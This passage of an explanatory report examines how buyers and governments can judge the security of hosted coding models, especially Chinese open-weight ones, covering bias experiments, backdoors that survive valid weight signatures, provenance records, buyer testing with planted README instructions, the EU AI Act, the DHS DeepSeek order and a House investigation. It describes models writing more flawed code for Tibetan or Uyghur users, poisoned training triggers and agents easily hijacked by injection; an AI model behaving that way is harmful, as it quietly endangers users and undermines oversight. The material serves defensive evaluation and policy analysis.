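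CrowdStrike has done half of a similar comparison by testing a smaller model, made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. CrowdStrike says this model often showed even more extreme biases than R1. Running the original Llama on the same prompts would complete the comparison and help show whether the bias came from R1's answers or was already in Llama.

Researchers could also test CrowdStrike's explanation by changing a model's internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of activity in R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 that is linked to Chinese government positions. The researchers turned this pattern up and down and measured the effect on answers to 30 political questions. The same method could be used while the model writes code for a Tibetan user. If turning the pattern down removed the extra flaws, that would support CrowdStrike's explanation.

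To separate the effect of country from the effect of training methods, the experiment would need several models from each country, matched as closely as possible in size, age and general coding ability. The researchers would give every model the same tasks, in more than one language, and would publish the tasks and planned comparisons before seeing any results.

Researchers would also need to test each model with dozens of neutral personas, such as restaurants, chess clubs and government agencies in many countries, to measure how much the vulnerability rate varies for nonpolitical reasons. A higher rate for a Tibetan restaurant would be meaningful only if it stood out from the rates for other restaurants.

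The scorers shouldn't know which persona each program was written for. A website for Uyghurs will probably mention them on its front page, so someone would have to replace such words before a person or a model judges the code. For many flaws, an automatic test would be better, such as one that tries to open the administrator's page without a password. The researchers would count refusals separately and compare code only on tasks that the model attempted for every persona.

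The test would also have to be much larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many answers for each persona:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The rates for industrial control systems were 22.8% and 27.2%, depending on whether the prompt mentioned Tibet, so $n$, the number of answers needed for each version, is about 1,500. CrowdStrike had 250 for each. Comparing many personas at once would require a stricter significance level and so even more answers.

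## What can a customer check about a hosted model, and what do governments require?

Few customers could run an experiment of that size. A company choosing a coding tool has to rely on the supplier's published information, the contract terms and the tool's behavior, each of which is weaker evidence than buyers often assume.

### What each piece of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
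|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card | What the developer claims about the model and its tests | Whether the claims are true, and what the developer left out |
| Signature on the weights file | That the file is the one the developer signed | Whether the training data was clean |
| Build record | Which system produced the model, and from which inputs | Whether those inputs were safe |
| AI bill of materials | Which components the supplier listed | Components the supplier left out or didn't know about |
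| Contract term | What the supplier has agreed to do | Whether the supplier is doing it |
| Independent audit | That certain controls worked when the auditor checked | Anything outside the auditor's scope |
| Tests of the model's outputs | How the model behaved on those inputs | How it behaves on other inputs, or after an update |

Suppliers of ordinary software can keep build records under a framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Each record states which system built a program, from which inputs and with which instructions. At the second and third of the framework's three build levels, the build system itself signs the record, which makes it harder for a single dishonest employee to forge. A similar record for a model could name the training program, the base model and the exact version of each dataset. An investigator with access to those datasets could then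 search them for poisoned data, but the record wouldn't show whether anyone had done so.

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of the models, datasets and software in a product. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both began as formats for listing software packages and now have fields for models and datasets. Programs can read both formats, so a company could search the lists for all its products at once. If researchers found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, for example, the company could find every tool whose supplier had listed Kimi as a base model.

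Suppliers fill in these lists themselves, and neither format prevents them from omitting something. With an open-weight model, outsiders sometimes catch an omission by inspecting the model's files, which customers of a hosted model don't have. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Rakuten AI 3.0, which launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3.

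An auditor can inspect some things that a customer can't. In a SOC 2 audit, the usual kind for cloud services, an accounting firm checks a supplier's security controls, often over several months. The firm might confirm that the supplier deletes customers' code on schedule and that former employees lose their access. It wouldn't normally search the training data for poison or the model for backdoors, so a buyer needs to read the audit's scope as well as its result.

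### A valid signature on a poisoned model

To sign a model, the developer first computes a hash of the weights file, $H(\theta)$. She then uses a private key, which only she holds, to produce a signature $s$ for that hash. Anyone who has her public key and a copy of the file, $\theta'$, can check whether

$$\text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, H(\theta'), s) = \text{true}$$

If the check succeeds, the copy is identical to the file she signed, unless somebody stole her key or broke the underlying mathematics.

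Suppose the developer unknowingly trained a model on files that teach it to name a loop counter `walrus` after a comment about tide tables, then signed the finished model. A customer who downloads the file and checks the signature will find it valid, even though the model has the backdoor. If an engineer then retrains a copy until the backdoor disappears, that copy will fail the signature check because its weights have changed.

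The signature is still useful against other attacks, such as someone replacing the file on a download site, but a hosted customer usually can't check it. Even if the provider published the hash and the signature, the customer doesn't have the file, so she can't compute its hash. She also can't tell whether the server used that file to answer her request. Some processors can produce a signed statement of what a server has loaded, which is called remote attestation. A provider could use this to let customers confirm which file was running, though they would learn nothing more about its training data.

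### What a buyer can do without the weights

The customer can start by choosing a fixed model version, if the tool allows it. Many providers sell a model under a dated name as well as a general name that moves to the newest version. Choosing the dated name prevents planned changes until the provider retires that version, but the customer still has to trust the provider to keep serving the same model under that name. Cursor's frequent releases of Composer would make a fixed version hard to maintain. The harness needs a fixed version too, because an update can change the system prompt or the rules for approving commands.

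She can then repeat a standard set of coding tasks after every update. A company might write 50 tasks that resemble its own work, keep them private so that they don't enter training data, and run each one ten times. Some should test whether the finished code blocks actions it is supposed to prevent. For the online shop's invoice page, an automatic test could log in as one customer, request another's invoice, and check that the request is refused. Another task could include a README with a harmless planted instruction like the one in the parcelrate example, to see whether the agent follows it.

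Suppose 10% of the 500 answers fail the security tests before an update and 16% fail afterwards. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.16 \times 0.84}{500}} \approx 0.021$$

The rise of six percentage points is nearly three standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain it. A rise from 10% to 12% would be only about one standard error, and the company would probably miss it. Answers to the same task also tend to resemble each other, so the standard error understates the uncertainty about the company's other work. Adding new tasks would reduce that uncertainty more than repeating the same ones.

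Finding no failures in a test doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each answer independently has probability $p$ of containing a flaw, the chance of seeing no flaws in $n$ answers is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ of roughly $3/n$, or 0.6% for 500 answers. The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test, so a backdoor with an unusual trigger could work every time the trigger appears and still never show up in the company's tests.

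The company should therefore treat generated code like code from a stranger. It can scan the code for known flaws, check that any new package is the intended one, and have a person review changes to logins, payments and build files. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that the delivery company DoorDash similarly treats the inputs, outputs and proposed actions of the Chinese open-weight models it uses as untrusted. DoorDash also checks model files against hashes and accepts only secure file formats, since some older formats can hide a program that runs when the file opens. A customer of a hosted model can take all of these precautions except the file checks.

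A contract can cover some of what tests can't. The buyer can ask the supplier to name the base model, the company that hosts it, and any model whose outputs were used for training. The buyer can also ask for notice before any of these change, with enough time to run tests and the right to leave if the change is unacceptable. If Composer's customers had had such a clause and Cursor had complied, they would have learned about Kimi from Cursor instead of from a stranger who used a proxy.

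These steps work best against accidental changes and common flaws, but do little against a backdoor whose trigger nobody has guessed or a disguised flaw that scanners and reviewers both miss. A provider that doesn't know its training data is poisoned can answer the buyer's questions honestly but incorrectly. The buyer also can't confirm from outside that the provider has deleted her code.

### What the EU requires

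The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which include most models behind coding tools, to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement also covers open-weight models. It has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

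The Commission's template asks for much less detail than a full list of training data. Developers name the largest public datasets they used and give the total amount of data in broad ranges. For material from their own web crawlers, they list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content collected, though smaller companies can list fewer.

A buyer couldn't find poisoned files this way. All public GitHub repositories share one domain, so a single entry would cover an attacker's few hundred files, and almost every coding model's summary would contain that entry. The poisoned documents in the 250-document study were also far too small a share of the training data to stand out in such a summary.

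The template is more helpful on the other provenance questions. Developers who modified an existing model must identify it. Developers must also disclose whether they trained on data from their users and whether they used other AI models to generate training data.

The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a developer too if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Cursor says its own training of Composer 2 took about three times as much compute as training the base model, which is well over the threshold. Assuming Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, Cursor would have to provide a summary of the data used in its own training if it offered the model in the EU, and Moonshot would be responsible for Kimi's training data.

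The Act also entitles companies that build products on a general-purpose model to technical information from its developer, including the type and origin of the training data. Some open-weight models are exempt from this requirement. The vendor of a coding tool may therefore know more about the model than its customers do, and a large customer could ask the vendor to share what it is allowed to.

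### Guidance in the US and the G7

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published guidance on AI data security with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. They advised organisations to record where data comes from, keep a signed history of changes, and use hashes to detect tampering. They also discussed ways that web datasets can be poisoned, including the expired-domain attack described earlier. The guidance is voluntary and mainly helps organisations that hold the data, but a customer of a hosted model can use it as a list of questions for the provider.

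In 2025, a G7 group led by the German and Italian cybersecurity agencies set out a shared vision for extending software bills of materials to AI models and datasets. If countries agree on the contents, a supplier could prepare one list for all of them. The G7 can't compel suppliers to publish the list, so its effect depends on whether governments and large buyers demand it in their contracts.

### The order against DeepSeek

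The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to remove them from their systems. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 is dated 24 July 2026, but the department made it public only on 19 October. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* instead dates the secretary's letter 26 June.

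DHS issued the order under a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing, after a council that reviews such risks recommended it. The order doesn't cover national security systems, which fall under other authorities. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the order doesn't ban private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies had 60 days from the order's date to request exceptions, so the deadline passed before the public notice appeared. The secretary must review the order every year.

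The department's main reasons concern DeepSeek's own online service, which collects personal information about users and stores data on servers in China, where the government has broad powers to demand access. DHS also said the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. The department cited flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app as evidence, but flaws in an app aren't evidence of flaws in the model's weights. Code sent to a copy of the model on an American server doesn't reach DeepSeek unless the surrounding software sends it there. CyberScoop also points out that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models.

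The order nevertheless requires agencies to remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That clearly covers a coding tool that runs a DeepSeek model. It is less clear whether it covers a tool that runs a model trained on DeepSeek's outputs, such as the Llama model trained on R1's answers. To find out how a tool's model was trained, an agency would often have to ask the vendor, which might have to ask its own suppliers. In ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam says the wording raises questions about software provenance, and that the challenge will be making such requirements clear and technically enforceable.

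### The House investigation

On 29 April 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives opened a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Andrew Garbarino chairs the Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar chairs the Select Committee on China. They began with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that they asked each company how it used Chinese models, why it had chosen them, and what contact it had had with their developers.

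The letter to Anysphere was about Composer 2. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) quotes the chairmen's argument that Chinese companies distil American models and release the results without the original safeguards. Moonshot was one of the companies publicly accused of doing so. The argument concerns criminals and hostile governments getting a capable model, and it doesn't imply that Composer writes insecure code for its customers.

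The letter to Airbnb was about Alibaba's Qwen models, which Airbnb used for customer service and had publicly called "fast and cheap". The chairmen wrote that firms adopting such models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". Airbnb replied that it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran a limited number of Chinese ones only through approved US-based providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

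The chairmen had softened their tone by late July, when they wrote to DoorDash. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) quotes them acknowledging that Chinese open-weight models can offer lower costs, more customisation and an alternative to a few large providers. They called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications".

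The committees published their report on 20 November. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced it under the headline "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) drew on documents and briefings from the three companies, classified briefings, and meetings with agencies, AI developers and academics. They reached five findings:

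1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them for cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance.
3. Much of the apparent Chinese progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply training data.
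4. China deliberately distributes open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them, with state support, and its companies have begun to charge for that dependence.
5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

The evidence for the first two is fairly concrete. Uren cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens in its American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, and its figures exclude companies that run models on their own machines. Uren also reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, though the committees didn't work out what it costs a company to host a model itself.

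For the fourth finding, the committees cite new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A company that already has the weights could keep using them within its licence, but it might not get the next version.

The fifth finding matters most to a customer worried about security, and it has the weakest public evidence. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and argues that any AI system may have risks that are hard to detect, wherever it comes from. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Safak notes that the committees didn't establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information. The report has a classified annex, which might contain more evidence.

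The committees also describe attacks on South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacks are a reason to worry about what attackers can download, but they aren't evidence against using the model in a customer's product. Removing DeepSeek from the banks' own software wouldn't have stopped the attacker from using it.

### The 12 recommendations

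The committees made 12 recommendations, several of which seem to combine more than one measure. Yeni Safak describes them most fully, and Mint and *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) add details.

| Aim | Measures |
|---|---|
| Offer American alternatives | Start a national open-weight programme with public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training. Make trusted American technology easier to obtain abroad |
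| Identify the models in use | Set a standard for recording a model's origin. Create an AI bill of materials |
| Restrict Chinese models | Extend the DeepSeek restrictions to other Chinese models in federal systems and contract work. Remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them |
| Find and share threats | Evaluate Chinese models systematically. Improve information sharing, with a dedicated channel for intelligence on AI threats. Have CISA coordinate incident reports, and set up an independent board to investigate serious cases |
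| Deter extraction | Act more firmly against unauthorised distillation. Examine sales of American training data to Chinese laboratories |
| Set lasting rules | Agree common standards with allies, and avoid regulation that would hold back American AI |

The proposed bill of materials would let companies and agencies see which models and components their systems contain. Of the recommendations, this one would probably help customers of coding tools most. If it covered base models and suppliers filled it in honestly, Composer 2's customers would have known about Kimi at launch, and an agency could tell whether a tool fell under the DeepSeek order. It would be just as useful if researchers found a serious flaw in an American model. It wouldn't reveal poisoned training data that the supplier hadn't found.

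None of the recommendations had become law when the committees published them. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes related bills from November. One would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board, which would have no power to regulate or punish. Another would have CISA help civilian agencies find the AI agents on their networks, limit what each agent can access, monitor the agents and shut them off if necessary. The second bill would address the access problems behind many injection attacks, whichever country the model came from.

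Cursor promised the committees only that it would explore dropping Chinese open-weight models, and it set no date. According to the committees, as quoted by Asianet Newsable, it cited "geopolitical risk" rather than a flaw in Kimi. The decision may have been easier because Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models, which Cursor has helped train, according to Mint.

### The case against banning models by origin

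Cost is the most obvious argument against a ban. The price per token matters more for a coding agent than for a chatbot that answers one question, because the agent keeps resending its context. A ban would affect start-ups most, and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told CNBC that the administration may worry about harming them, according to Outlook India.

A company that runs an open-weight model itself, or rents it from an American host, sends no code to the developer. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* adds that competition between hosts pushes prices towards the cost of the computing. A rule against sending code to servers in China would address the main privacy concern in the DeepSeek order and still allow both arrangements. The rule wouldn't address anything harmful the model learned in training.

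A ban by country also doesn't account for how individual models behave. In the tests described earlier, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2 did well, but agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were easy to hijack. A ban on Chinese models would exclude all three and admit any American model, even one that did badly in the same tests. It also wouldn't keep poisoned web pages out of training data, since a developer in any country might collect them.

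Supporters of origin rules can reply that testing has limits too. If nobody can reliably find a backdoor with an unknown trigger, a cautious buyer may reasonably consider who had the opportunity and motive to plant one, and whether a government could order them to. The committees add that waiting is expensive. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment in American phone networks years after the first warning, and a model that other companies have adapted and renamed would be harder to trace than a radio on a tower. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies will, as always, ignore security for a lower initial cost.

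This reply is strongest for a few sensitive government systems, where one hidden flaw could do great damage and the extra cost of another model is tolerable. It is weaker for an ordinary company, which has no particular reason to expect sabotage and can get more protection from sandboxes and code review.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that a general ban could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, because the models are freely available online. He and Remler preferred rules for companies that sell to the government, along with published findings about security risks. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, argues in Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that the US has to lead on open models itself.

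The Trump administration is reportedly considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models. Asianet Newsable reports that the aim is to "name and shame" them. The disclosures would tell customers something they often can't find out themselves, but only about models from one country. Requiring companies to name every base model would give customers the same information without singling out Chinese models as the dangerous ones.
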